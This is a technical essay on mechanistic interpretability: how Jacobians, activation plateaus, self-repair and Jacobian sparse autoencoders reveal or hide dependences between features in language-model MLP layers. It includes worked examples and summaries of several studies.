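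Gates often switch between ordinary prompts. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) moved an early activation of Qwen2-0.5B, a gated model, in steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another, and counted how many of the 4,864 gates in the last layer had a different sign at the end. For prompts with different meanings, the count was in the hundreds or thousands, so the Jacobians at the two ends probably differ in many neurons. But the model's final output seemed to make only one large jump along the way, so most of these switches probably have little effect on their own.

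### Redundancy and self-repair

The dependences described so far become visible when we change the right variable by enough. Redundancy can hide a dependence from that test as well. Consider

$$f(a,b)=\min(1,\;a+b)$$

at a = b = 1. The sum is 2, so small changes in either variable have no effect and both slopes are 0. Setting a to 0 leaves the output at 1, because b alone is enough to keep it there, and the same holds for b. Only when both variables go to 0 does the output fall to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network of this kind to show that removing inputs one at a time can fail just as gradients do. Compared with a reference at which both inputs are 0, DeepLIFT assigns each of them half of the output.

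By the definitions used so far, this function is locally sparse at a = b = 1. It is also sparse around that point over the range from 0 to 1 in each variable, because changing either variable alone within that range has no effect. It is not globally sparse over the same values, because the output follows a when b = 0 and follows b when a = 0. The range test correctly measures the effect of changing one variable at a time, but finding what produces the output requires changing several variables together.

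Testing every pair of features soon takes a lot of compute. With 16 active features there are 120 pairs, and a dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million. Testing pairs may also miss a dependence. If the output is min(1, a + b + c) and all three variables equal 1, we can remove any two of them and see no change.

Language models contain a more active form of redundancy. When a researcher removes one part, later parts sometimes change their behaviour and make up for some of the loss. McGrath and colleagues studied this as self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). A toy version is

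$$M=m+\mathrm{ReLU}(2-m)$$

Here m is one part's contribution to the score of the correct answer, and the ReLU is a later backup that turns on when m is small. At m = 3 the backup is off and the slope is 1, so the predicted effect of removing m is −3. The exact effect is only −1, because the backup then contributes 2. At m = 1 the backup is already on, and a small rise in m lowers it by the same amount, so the slope is 0. Removing m also changes nothing, but raising m to 3 raises M from 2 to 3. Self-repair can therefore make the slope overstate an edge's effect at one input and hide the edge at another.

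A *direct effect* is the change in the output when a part changes and all later parts keep their original behaviour. At m = 3, the direct effect of removing m is −3. Kramár and colleagues, following McGrath and colleagues, note that activation patching often gives a part less importance than its direct effect does when later parts compensate for its loss. To predict what happens when we delete a part, we need the total effect, which includes this compensation, but the total effect can understate how much the part contributes while it is present.

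Derivatives can also give a very inaccurate total when a direct effect and an indirect effect nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the effect through a later layer is −4.5, so the total is 0.5. If the derivative overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, giving −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

To find such cases, Kramár and colleagues cut the gradient through one layer at a time and recompute the estimate each time. They then sum the absolute values of these estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. In a 24-layer model where the indirect effect runs through only one layer, this raises the estimate in the example from 0.05 to about 0.27. This is still below the true 0.5, but the part now ranks much higher and is more likely to get an exact test. The procedure takes one extra backward pass per layer.

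In Pythia-12B, the procedure corrected three especially large false negatives among MLP neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, which is possible only if indirect effects largely offset it. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain it. The problem tends to depend on the prompts, and Kramár and colleagues found that the procedure helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs.

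### Flat regions in real models

Janiak and colleagues tested whether whole models, not only single neurons or heads, are flat around the activations that ordinary text produces. For each of two prompts, they recorded the activation vector after the first layer at the last token. They then replaced one prompt's vector with each of 50 evenly spaced mixtures of the two vectors, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final activation moved from its original value.

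If the model responded linearly, the distance would grow at a constant rate. This roughly happened in Qwen2-0.5B for sentences with similar meanings, such as two that differ only in whether the last word is "mist" or "dust". For pairs like "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, and then hardly changed again. In a larger test, Janiak and colleagues used 1,000 unrelated pairs of prompts from books and models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical jump became sharper in larger models and with more training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so the architecture alone does not produce the flat regions, which other researchers call activation plateaus.

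In an earlier experiment on GPT-2 small, Stefan Heimersheim measured how wide a plateau is by rotating activations in random directions while keeping their length constant (*Interim research report*, 2024). For activations from real text, the model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Randomly generated activations had no such plateau. He cautioned that there could be trivial explanations, since the result might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations that don't occur in normal use.

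Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They repeated the interpolation while holding the outputs of either the attention blocks or the MLP blocks at their average. Fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus, while fixing the attention outputs changed the curves little. Softmax therefore wasn't the main cause here, although it can produce plateaus in principle, as the attention example shows. The plateaus were almost the same in a version of the model without layer normalization, an operation that rescales activations. They became flatter, and their borders sharper, with every additional layer between the change and the measurement.

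At each step of the interpolation in the same experiment, Shinkle and Heimersheim also computed the Jacobian of each MLP layer and measured its overall size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This size was low on the plateaus and peaked sharply at the border between them. Ordinary text puts the model on a plateau, so a Jacobian computed there underestimates how strongly the layer responds once a change crosses the border.

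A Jacobian can be small without being sparse, because all its entries may have shrunk together. A count of edges above a fixed cut-off would then be lower on the plateau than at the border. It is safer to compare entries with the overall size of the Jacobian, and to compute that size along the whole path of the planned change.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved activations around a circle and measured how fast the output of a group of layers changed with the angle. Each natural activation lay in a region where the output changed slowly, and on a circle through two natural activations, a stretch of fast change separated their regions. Artificial activations with similar statistics also lay in regions of slow change,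 but pairs of them generally shared one region. On 128 new pairs, the height of this barrier of fast change distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with a score between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The speed at the activation did not separate the two groups, so we cannot tell from the size of a derivative at the starting point whether a barrier is nearby. Crossing a barrier can change the model's behavior. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one region for refusing a request and another for complying. Pushing a single token's activation into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request.

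For a graph of features, we also want to know whether plateaus end sooner along feature directions than along others. Heimersheim's first report, which used differences between real activations as stand-ins for features, suggested that they do. He later wrote that he had become less confident in that result because of a follow-up with an improved baseline, Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). In that study, changes along SAE features had a larger or smaller effect than changes along the baseline directions, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it keeps active.

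Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, returned to the question with six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They obtained candidate features from matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", by averaging the differences between the activations. They rotated an early activation towards one such direction, or towards a mixture of two, and recorded the angle at which the effect on a late layer passed a threshold. If the angles for the two single directions are α₁ and α₂, the angle α for a mixture with proportions cos φ and sin φ approximately satisfies

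$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1$$

An exponent p of 2 means the two directions are not special compared with their mixtures. An exponent above 2 means the plateau extends further for a mixture than for a single feature. The measured exponent was about 2.3 for the candidate features and about 2 for random directions. SAE features, tested only in Gemma-2-9B, also gave values above 2, though smaller ones. The difference is consistent but modest. If the plateau ends at the same angle for both single directions, an exponent of 2.3 means the sine of that angle is only about 5 percent larger for an even mixture than for either direction alone.

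Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions in every model family they tried except Gemma, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B with their rotation method.

Flatness around real activations may not carry over to activations that researchers assemble from features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that artificial activations built from SAE features lack the plateaus that surround real ones. A researcher who edits several features at once may create such an activation, and the small derivatives measured on ordinary text would then poorly predict how the model responds to further changes.

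## How linear are MLP layers between sparse features?

Gates and saturation make a Jacobian misleading because they change a function's slope from one input to another. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so one derivative predicts the effect of a change of any size. Farnik and colleagues rely on this fact in their work on Jacobian sparse autoencoders (JSAEs), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. A JSAE is a pair of SAEs, one on each side of an MLP layer, trained with a penalty that makes the Jacobian between their features sparse. Farnik and colleagues tested whether the layers respond linearly to changes in single features, and found that they mostly do.

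### Two SAEs around one layer

The first SAE rewrites the layer's input x as a set of coefficients, and the second does the same for the output y. To get from input coefficients to output coefficients, we decode the first set into a vector, run the MLP layer f on it, and encode the result:

$$f_s = e_y\circ f\circ d_x\circ \tau_k$$

The steps run from right to left, where d is a decoder, e is an encoder that ends in TopK selection, and τ is the TopK selection rule. The first step, τ, doesn't change the coefficients, because at most k of them are nonzero already. Farnik and colleagues include it because it makes the derivative with respect to every unselected input feature exactly zero.

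They train both SAEs at once to minimize

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the rebuilt vectors. The third is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, and λ sets the penalty's strength. When λ is zero, training produces two ordinary SAEs.

An L1 penalty falls by the same amount when an entry drops from 0.02 to 0.01 as when one drops from 0.50 to 0.49. A penalty on squares would fall 33 times as much in the second case, so it would leave many small entries in place. The authors tried about a dozen other penalties and only SCAD seemed slightly better, but they kept L1 because it is simpler.

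The SAEs could also lower the penalty without removing any dependence. Making the output coefficients ten times smaller and the output decoder's directions ten times longer would leave the rebuilt vector unchanged but shrink every Jacobian entry tenfold. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the decoder's directions to length 1 after every training step.

### The Jacobian of the active features

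With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a training batch, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But only k features are active on each side at any token, and all other entries are zero by definition. With k equal to 32, this leaves 1,024 entries per token. For GPT-2-style layers, the chain rule gives them directly:

$$J_{\text{active}}=\big(W_y^{\text{enc}}W_2\big)\;\mathrm{diag}\big(\varphi'(z)\big)\;\big(W_1W_x^{\text{dec}}\big),\qquad z=W_1\hat x+b_1$$

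The encoder and decoder matrices contain only the rows and columns of the selected features. If A is the product on the left and B the product on the right, a single entry is

$$J_{ij}=\sum_\ell A_{i\ell}\,\varphi'(z_\ell)\,B_{\ell j}$$

B is how much input feature j shifts the input of hidden neuron ℓ, φ′ is the slope of that neuron, and A is how much the neuron contributes to output feature i. A and B consist of fixed weights, so once the features are selected, only the slopes depend on the input. If each neuron's slope were the same at every token, we could compute one table from the weights and read all the Jacobians from it.

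The small layer with the outputs p and q shows the effect of the middle factor. If we treat a and b as the input features and p and q as the output features, the Jacobian at a = 5 and b = 1 is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The derivative of p with respect to b is zero because the two neurons contribute −1 and +1, which cancel. At a = 1 and b = 5 the first neuron is off, so the top left number in the middle matrix becomes 0. Only the second neuron's +1 remains, so the derivative becomes 1, although no weight has changed.

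This formula makes the penalty practical to compute. Training a JSAE pair on Pythia-70m for 100 million tokens took 72 minutes on one GPU, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

### How sparse the Jacobian becomes

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs on three models from the Pythia family, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They counted how many of the 1,024 entries exceeded various cut-offs and averaged the counts over 10 million tokens. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, JSAEs had far fewer large entries than ordinary SAEs, and the result was similar in the smaller models.

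The typical size of a Jacobian entry differs a lot between the layers they examined. For each input-output feature pair, they averaged the absolute value of the entry over the tokens where both features were active. The table shows the median and mean of these averages across all pairs.

| Model and layer | Median pair | Mean over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0133 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
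| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of pairs have much larger entries, as we would expect of a sparse Jacobian. A cut-off of 0.01 is close to the typical entry in the smallest model but about 15 times the typical entry in the largest, so counts that use this cut-off aren't comparable between models.

The sparsity reduces accuracy somewhat. Farnik and colleagues measured the loss by replacing the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and recording how much its next-token predictions worsened. With λ at about 0.5 for Pythia-410m and 1 for Pythia-70m, the predictions were only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs, while the Jacobian was much sparser. With λ above 1, every measure of quality got worse. Almost all of the deterioration was in the output SAE. This matters for the graph because a short list of edges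 is of little use if the output features no longer describe the layer's output well. The features' automated interpretability scores were about the same as for ordinary SAEs.

As a control, they repeated the procedure on models with randomized weights. For both JSAEs and ordinary SAEs, the Jacobians were sparser in the trained models than in the randomized ones. The penalty also had a larger effect in the trained models. They conclude that models learn sparse connections during training.

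### Does a smaller Jacobian only look sparser?

A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the post that announced the method, objected to the comparison with random models. The commenter argued that training might only have multiplied the layer's output by a small constant, which would lower the count of large Jacobian entries without removing any dependence.

The penalty causes a similar problem when we compare JSAEs with ordinary SAEs, because an L1 penalty makes entries smaller in general. The post acknowledges this. Farnik and colleagues address it in an appendix by comparing several norms of the Jacobian:

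$$\|J\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The higher p is, the more the Lp norm depends on the largest entries. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. If the whole Jacobian shrinks by some factor, every norm falls by that factor. If it becomes sparser, the L1 and L2 norms fall while the L4 and L∞ norms stay nearly the same. For example, we can start with ten entries, one equal to 1 and nine equal to 0.3, and change them in two ways.

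| Entries | Number above 0.1 | L1 | L2 | L4 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and nine of 0.3 | 10 | 3.70 | 1.35 | 1.02 | 1 |
| All multiplied by 0.2 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 1 and nine of 0.03 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same count above the cut-off, but the norms show that only the last row is sparser than the first. Farnik and colleagues measured the norms in layer 4 of Pythia-70m and found that the penalty had made the Jacobian slightly smaller, but most of the change was a real increase in sparsity.

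This is a good answer for the comparison between JSAEs and ordinary SAEs, although the evidence comes from a single layer. It doesn't cover the comparison with random models, which is the one the reader had questioned. One of the paper's authors agreed in the discussion that more data on that comparison would be useful, but said it was not a central claim of the paper.

The reader suggested a measure that ignores scale, such as the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. The author preferred to divide by the L4 or L∞ norm before counting, because the L2 norm depends too much on the many small entries. In a Jacobian with 1,024 entries, 1,023 entries of 0.0125 together contribute about as much to the L2 norm as a single entry of 0.4.

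None of these norms solves the reader's second problem, which is that individual features can have different scales. If a model's activations were ten times larger along one output feature's direction, that feature's row of the Jacobian would be ten times larger too, and more of its edges would pass the cut-off. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) faced a similar problem when comparing the Jacobians of MLP layers in Google's Gemma models with those of transcoders, which are wider layers trained to imitate an MLP layer while using few active neurons. Gemma rescales each number in the layer's output separately. The paper leaves out this rescaling because fewer than ten neurons or features would otherwise dominate the comparison at many layers.

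Multiplying a Jacobian entry by the input feature's coefficient and dividing by the output feature's coefficient removes the scale of both features. For a linear function, the result is the share of the output coefficient that would disappear if we removed the input feature. The table shows the result for three strong edges that Farnik and colleagues list for layer 15 of Pythia-410m. They give the largest values within a 16-token passage, so the last column assumes that the three values used for each edge come from the same token.

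| Where the features are active | Jacobian entry | Input coefficient | Output coefficient | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "didn", "isn" and similar, before "'t" | 0.40 | 19.4 | 6.2 | 125% |
| "there" | 0.33 | 0.57 | 4.7 | 4% |
| "non-" | 0.25 | 16.6 | 4.1 | 101% |

The Jacobian entry for "there" is larger than the entry for "non-", but removing its input feature would lower the output feature by only 4 percent, because the input feature is barely active in that passage. For "non-", the input feature seems to account for the whole output coefficient. Ranking these two edges by their Jacobian entries alone would therefore give the wrong order for the effect of removing the input feature.

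### What happens when one feature changes

To test for linearity, Farnik and colleagues took the coefficients at a real token and chose one active input feature and one active output feature at random. They varied the input feature's coefficient, kept the other input coefficients fixed, and recorded the output feature's coefficient. The varied coefficient ranged from 0, which removes the feature, to either 5 or its original value plus 1, whichever was higher. Since the median coefficient was 2.5, the range included doubling the feature in only about half of the cases.

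In a sample of 10,000 such functions, 88 percent were linear, 10 percent had the shape of a JumpReLU, and 2 percent had neither shape. Farnik and colleagues do not name the model when they give these percentages, but they plot a sample of the same size for layer 3 of Pythia-70m. They report the same overall pattern for other layers and for the two larger models. JSAEs gave a noticeably higher share of linear functions than ordinary SAEs, so the linearity depends partly on the choice of features, not only on the layer.

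A JumpReLU is zero up to a threshold, then jumps and continues as a straight line. Here it arises from TopK selection. An output feature's coefficient can vary linearly with the input while the feature is selected, but it drops to zero when the feature's score falls out of the top k.

For the edge between the contraction features, for example, a linear response would lower the output by 125 percent of its value when the input feature is removed. A coefficient cannot fall below zero, so the response must stop being linear before the input feature reaches zero.

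It is less clear why so many of the functions are linear, given that each neuron's activation function is curved. One plausible reason is that a neuron's input is a sum over 32 features, so changing one feature usually moves the neuron only a short distance along its curve. The small deviations from linearity may also partly cancel across neurons. This explanation does not apply when many features change at once.

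Farnik and colleagues also estimated the second derivative of each function by comparing its values at inputs 0.005 apart. On average it was extremely small, and for most functions it was effectively zero. But this average can't rule out jumps, because a jump produces a large positive estimate and a large negative one, which cancel.

A more direct check is to subtract 1 from an input coefficient and compare the size of the change in the output with the size of the Jacobian entry. For a linear function, the two are equal. They were nearly equal for 97.7 percent of 10 million pairs in layer 15 of Pythia-410m, and for 97.5 percent of 10,000 pairs in layer 3 of Pythia-70m.

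Subtracting 1 from a typical coefficient of 2.5 reduces it by 40 percent, which is a much larger change than a derivative describes but a smaller one than removing the feature. If an output feature turns off only when the input coefficient falls below 1, the Jacobian's prediction passes this test but would fail for complete removal. Since about 10 percent of the functions had a jump somewhere in the range, the error rate for removal is probably higher than 2.5 percent.

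### Near-zero entries with large effects

In most of the failures, the Jacobian entry is close to zero, but subtracting 1 from the input coefficient changes the output a lot. Farnik and colleagues found this in roughly 2.5 percent of the pairs they plotted for Pythia-410m and in 2.1 percent of those for Pythia-70m. Another 0.4 percent of the Pythia-70m pairs were outliers of other kinds.

They attribute the pattern to JumpReLU-like functions that start close to their jump. For example, suppose an output feature has a score of 1.0005 and needs at least 1 to be selected. If the slope is 0.002, subtracting 1 from the input coefficient lowers the score to 0.9985. Based on the slope, the output coefficient should also fall by 0.002, but it falls by 1.0005, to zero, because the feature is no longer selected.

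A rate of 2.1 percent is about 22 of the 1,024 pairs at each token. There are 32 active input features, so if the explanation is right, subtracting 1 from one of them pushes about 0.7 output features out of the selection on average. Another feature usually replaces the one pushed out, but the sample excludes the replacement because it was not active at the start.

The 97.5 percent also includes many pairs that are easy to predict. Most entries in a sparse Jacobian are near zero, and if the effect is near zero too, the prediction counts as correct. Suppose that subtracting 1 has a large effect in 5 percent of all pairs, and that 2.1 percent of all pairs have a large effect but a near-zero entry. The Jacobian then misses 42 percent of the large effects, even though it predicts 97.5 percent of the pairs correctly. To judge a graph of edges, we need to know what share of the large effects it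 includes, which the overall percentage doesn't measure.

The 88 percent of functions that are linear include some with a slope near zero, because a constant function is also linear. The output of those functions barely depends on the input.

Still, the result is strong evidence that GELU neurons don't often hide dependences between features by being flat at the starting point. If they did, many smooth functions would start flat and become steep, but such functions could make up at most 2 percent of the sample. Even within that 2 percent, Farnik and colleagues found that the slope usually changed slowly. For the pairs they tested, selection was therefore a larger source of error than curvature.

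### What the tests leave out

The tests cover only pairs in which both features are active. In Pythia-70m, with 32,768 features on each side, this is about one pair in a million at any given token. The Jacobian is zero for all other pairs by definition, so those zeros are not measurements. An input feature that is absent at a token might have a strong effect if someone added it, and an output feature just below the selection threshold might become active after a small change. Someone who wants to steer a model by adding a feature needs to know about these effects.

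Each test also changes one coefficient while holding the others fixed. A function can be linear in each variable separately and still contain products of variables, so the tests do not measure what happens when several features change together. Even where a test finds a linear relationship, the slope can differ at the next token, where other features are present.

The JSAE authors expected it to be fairly easy to extend the method to gated layers. Computing the Jacobian does seem easy. We can put the gated layer's Jacobian between the same encoder and decoder matrices, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* already computes the layer's Jacobian at individual tokens in Gemma. But this doesn't show whether gated layers respond as linearly as Pythia's. Another reader of *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* doubted that JSAEs would work as well on gated layers, citing evidence that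 transcoders perform worse on them.

The tests do not include attention, the layer normalization before the MLP, or the skip connection that adds the MLP's input to its output. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, extended the formula to the skip connection and a simple kind of normalization:

$$J=W_y^{\text{enc}}\big(I+W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\varphi'(z))\,W_1\,\mathrm{diag}(h'(\hat x))\big)W_x^{\text{dec}}$$

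Here I is the identity matrix, representing the skip connection, and h is a normalization function that acts on each number separately. Ordinary layer normalization does not have this form, because every output depends on the mean and variance of all the inputs. Attention is even harder to handle because it also connects tokens. For a 1,024-token text in GPT-2 small, Fillingham and colleagues estimate that the full Jacobian of one attention layer would take about 2.25 terabytes of memory.

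The linearity tests only covered models with up to 410 million parameters. Since the jumps between activation plateaus were sharper in larger models, we can't assume that MLP layers in much larger models are equally linear.

### A test that removes edges

A penalty on the Jacobian is useful if it produces a graph that still works after we delete its weak edges. Fillingham and colleagues tested this in a four-layer toy transformer with 216,000 parameters. They trained SAEs with 512 features around each MLP layer, which gives 262,144 possible edges per layer. They ranked the edges by integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, so the ranking did not depend on the derivative at a single point.

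They then kept only the strongest n edges. To compute each output feature, they set to zero every input feature that no longer had an edge to it and ran the layer again. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original model's. After repeating this for 35 values of n, they calculated the area under the resulting curve. A small area means a few edges are enough to preserve the predictions.

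Compared with ordinary TopK SAEs, JSAEs reduced the area by 24.5 percent at layer 1 and 9.6 percent at layer 2. They increased it by 14 percent at layer 3 and made it about seven times as large at layer 0, though the area there was tiny with ordinary SAEs. The total over the four layers fell by 8.5 percent. JSAEs did worse at layers 0 and 3 even though Fillingham and colleagues reported the best of 12 penalty strengths for each layer, which favours JSAEs. The researchers suggest that the right strength may lie outside the range they tried, or that these layers may be harder to make sparse in this way.

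This area also includes the damage from replacing the activations with rebuilt ones. In an appendix, Fillingham and colleagues exclude that damage by comparing each reduced graph with the complete graph instead of the original model. The area then fell much further at layers 1 and 2. At layer 2 it dropped from 1.03 to 0.095 (in units of 100,000) with the strongest penalty, and at layer 1 from 0.42 to 0.08 with a moderate one. At layer 3 it rose from 0.39 to at least 0.56 at every penalty strength.

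The penalty therefore makes the graph sparser under large changes at some layers but not others. Part of the gain at layer 2 may be an artefact. With the strongest penalty, the area relative to the original model rose from 1.57 to 4.03, so the SAEs became much worse at preserving the model's predictions. When SAEs capture less of a layer's output, deleting edges can do less damage. Fillingham and colleagues repeated part of their study on GPT-2 small, but only for TopK SAEs and for their own design, in which later SAEs reuse the features of earlier ones. The result for JSAEs therefore comes only from the toy model.

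The post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes sparse dictionaries for Pythia-70m in which every feature depends on a fixed set of earlier features. Training learns a table of zeros and ones that switches each connection on or off for all inputs. The post's author chose this over a Jacobian penalty because the deleted connections are exactly zero, so no cut-off is needed. He also observed that features in ordinary SAEs tend to be slightly sensitive to many earlier features, and that these weak connections can add up to a large effect.

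In early results, the rebuilt activations became more accurate as the author allowed more connections, but they remained poor even with all connections allowed, partly because many features never became active. The features he examined came from a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature, and he expects clear gains in interpretability only below about 20.

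## Does linearity in one feature carry over to many features at once?

Farnik and colleagues found that most output features respond linearly when one input feature changes and the others stay fixed. A function can pass that test for every one of its inputs without being linear. The simplest example is a product:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$$

With x₂ fixed at 3, the output is 3x₁, and with x₂ fixed at 0, the output is 0 for every x₁. Both are straight lines because the slope in x₁ always equals x₂, which the test holds fixed.

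At x₁ = x₂ = 0, both slopes are zero, and changing either variable alone has no effect, however large the change. Testing one variable at a time therefore makes the function look perfectly linear, with no edges. But setting both variables to 3 gives an output of 9.

Ordinary MLP layers can behave in the same way. Four GELU neurons are enough:

$$f(a,b)=\mathrm{GELU}(a+b)+\mathrm{GELU}(-a-b)-\mathrm{GELU}(a-b)-\mathrm{GELU}(b-a)$$

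The terms cancel in pairs whenever a or b is 0, so the output is 0 along both axes. At a = b = 1, the output is 1.91.

To detect a cross term like this, we have to change both variables together and subtract their separate effects:

$$f(\text{both})-f(\text{first only})-f(\text{second only})+f(\text{neither})$$

The interaction between two changes is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, and it is zero for a linear function. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) applies this idea to two whole MLP layers of GPT-2 small, in a task where the model completes a range of years. Replacing the output of one layer with an average lowers the model's preference for correct answers by 0.374, and replacing the output of the other lowers it by 0.517. These sum to 0.891, but replacing both lowers the preference by 1.107, so the interaction is 0.216.

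A function that is linear in each of 32 variables separately can contain a term for every subset of them, for a total of about 4.3 billion coefficients. A linear function has only 33, including the constant. If we vary each feature separately at one token and find straight lines, we learn the starting output and 32 slopes, which is 33 numbers.

Most SAE features have a coefficient of 0 at any given token. So if an output depends on the product of two features, the edge from either feature to the output is missing at every token where the other feature is 0.

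### Why a curved layer can pass the test

The post *Some additional SAE thoughts* describes an argument that once troubled its author. To understand an MLP layer, we need to understand its nonlinearity, because that is where the layer does new computation. SAE features seem to spread over many neurons, so each feature moves each neuron only slightly, and any smooth neuron is nearly linear over a small step. The important nonlinear computation may therefore happen somewhere that these features don't reveal.

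If this is right, one-feature tests may come out linear because the steps are small, even when the layer's computation is complicated. We can see how by adding up the steps. Suppose that 32 active features each contribute an amount c to the input of one neuron, which would otherwise be z. To second order, the neuron's output is

$$\varphi\Big(z+\sum_j c_j\Big)\approx\varphi(z)+\varphi'(z)\sum_j c_j+\tfrac12\varphi''(z)\Big[\sum_j c_j^2+2\sum_{j<k}c_jc_k\Big]$$

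One feature alone adds a linear term φ′c and a quadratic term ½φ″c². All 32 together multiply the linear term by 32 and the quadratic term by 32² = 1,024. Expanding the square gives 32 squared terms and 496 pairs, each counted twice, so about 97 percent of the quadratic term comes from the pairs, which don't appear when only one feature is tested.

The table compares predictions from the derivative with exact GELU values, starting from z = 0, where the slope is 0.5.

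| Contribution of each feature | One feature: predicted, exact | All 32: predicted, exact | Growth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00500, 0.00504 | 0.16, 0.20 | 1,007 times |
| 0.05 | 0.0250, 0.0260 | 0.80, 1.51 | 715 times |
| 0.10 | 0.0500, 0.0540 | 1.60, 3.20 | 401 times |

The error grows by a factor of less than 1,024 for larger contributions because GELU becomes straight again at high inputs. The error still matters, because with contributions of 0.05 the derivative is 4 percent too low for one feature and 47 percent too low for all 32.

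This is the worst case, in which every feature pushes the neuron the same way. If the contributions have random signs, the cross terms cancel on average, so the quadratic term grows by a factor of about 32 and the linear term typically by 5.7. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) gives a version of the curvature bound for changes in several directions at once, in which the error grows with the squared length of the total change. For 32 changes of length 1, that squared length is 32 if they are perpendicular and 1,024 if they all point the same way.

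The post's author no longer believes the original argument. He considers 100 neurons and a feature of length 1 that contributes 0.1 to each of them. If we also read the output along this direction, a coefficient x produces

$$y=100\times0.1\times\mathrm{GELU}(0.1x)=10\,\mathrm{GELU}(0.1x)$$

For x = 1 and x = −1, this gives 0.54 and −0.46, which is close to a straight line. A feature on a single neuron would give 0.84 and −0.16. But if x is 10 or −10, each neuron moves by 1, and the outputs are 8.4 and −1.6, ten times the single-neuron values. A feature spread over n neurons therefore needs a coefficient √n times as large to recover the full nonlinearity. The author had implicitly assumed a factor of n, which would have been much harder for a network to achieve.

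Scaling does not reveal the nonlinearity when a feature's direction has equal numbers of positive and negative entries. Since GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, a direction with 50 entries of 0.1 and 50 of −0.1 gives exactly y = 0.5x at every scale. Each neuron is still nonlinear, and whether the layer looks linear can depend on which output feature we record. If we instead add up all the neurons with a weight of 0.1, the output is 3.4 at both x = 10 and x = −10.

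Large coefficients also interfere with one another. A simulation with random features tested whether adding a squared term helped predict one feature's output from its input. When each feature used more neurons, fewer other active features were needed to make the improvement negligible. However, the other features varied at random, so they acted partly as noise, which can make a nonlinear relationship harder to detect without making it more linear.

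The post also distinguishes linearity from *homogeneity*, which means that scaling one input scales the output by the same factor. Linearity also requires the effects of different inputs to add up, but the simulation measures only homogeneity.

The factor of √n shows that features spread over many neurons can have nonlinear effects. But Farnik and colleagues varied coefficients over roughly their natural range and rarely found a smooth curve, so single features in those models do not usually seem large enough to produce one. Either the layers compute mostly linear functions of these features, or the nonlinear effects arise when several features act together. Varying one feature at a time can't distinguish these possibilities.

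### Linear maps fitted to all features

In a 2023 experiment, researchers let all features vary together, as they do in ordinary text. They trained SAEs before and after the MLP layers of Pythia-70M, then fitted functions to predict the output coefficients from the input coefficients. They compared a linear map, a linear map followed by a ReLU, and two versions of a small network with a hidden layer.

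The networks with a hidden layer had lower errors, while a final ReLU made little difference. The linear map's error was within 0.001 of the network's for 78 percent of output features in layer 1 and for 96 to 99 percent in layers 2 to 5. In layer 5, where the average gap was large, one feature had a gap of 1.56 and the next largest gap was 0.01.

They then added a penalty that pushed the weights of the linear map towards zero. Some of the resulting formulas were easy to read. One output feature was approximately

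$$0.26\,(\text{"former"})+0.23\,(\text{"old"})+0.10\,(\text{"young"})$$

where each name stands for the input feature that responds to that word. Another output feature responded to "said" except after a quotation, which the map expressed as a positive weight on a general "said" feature and a negative weight on one for "said" after quotes.

The linear maps did not explain the features with the largest gaps. Many of these features responded very strongly to the first tokens of a text and to the first full stop or line break. The researchers fitted small networks to such features, but most of the hidden units they examined in layer 3 had no clear meaning.

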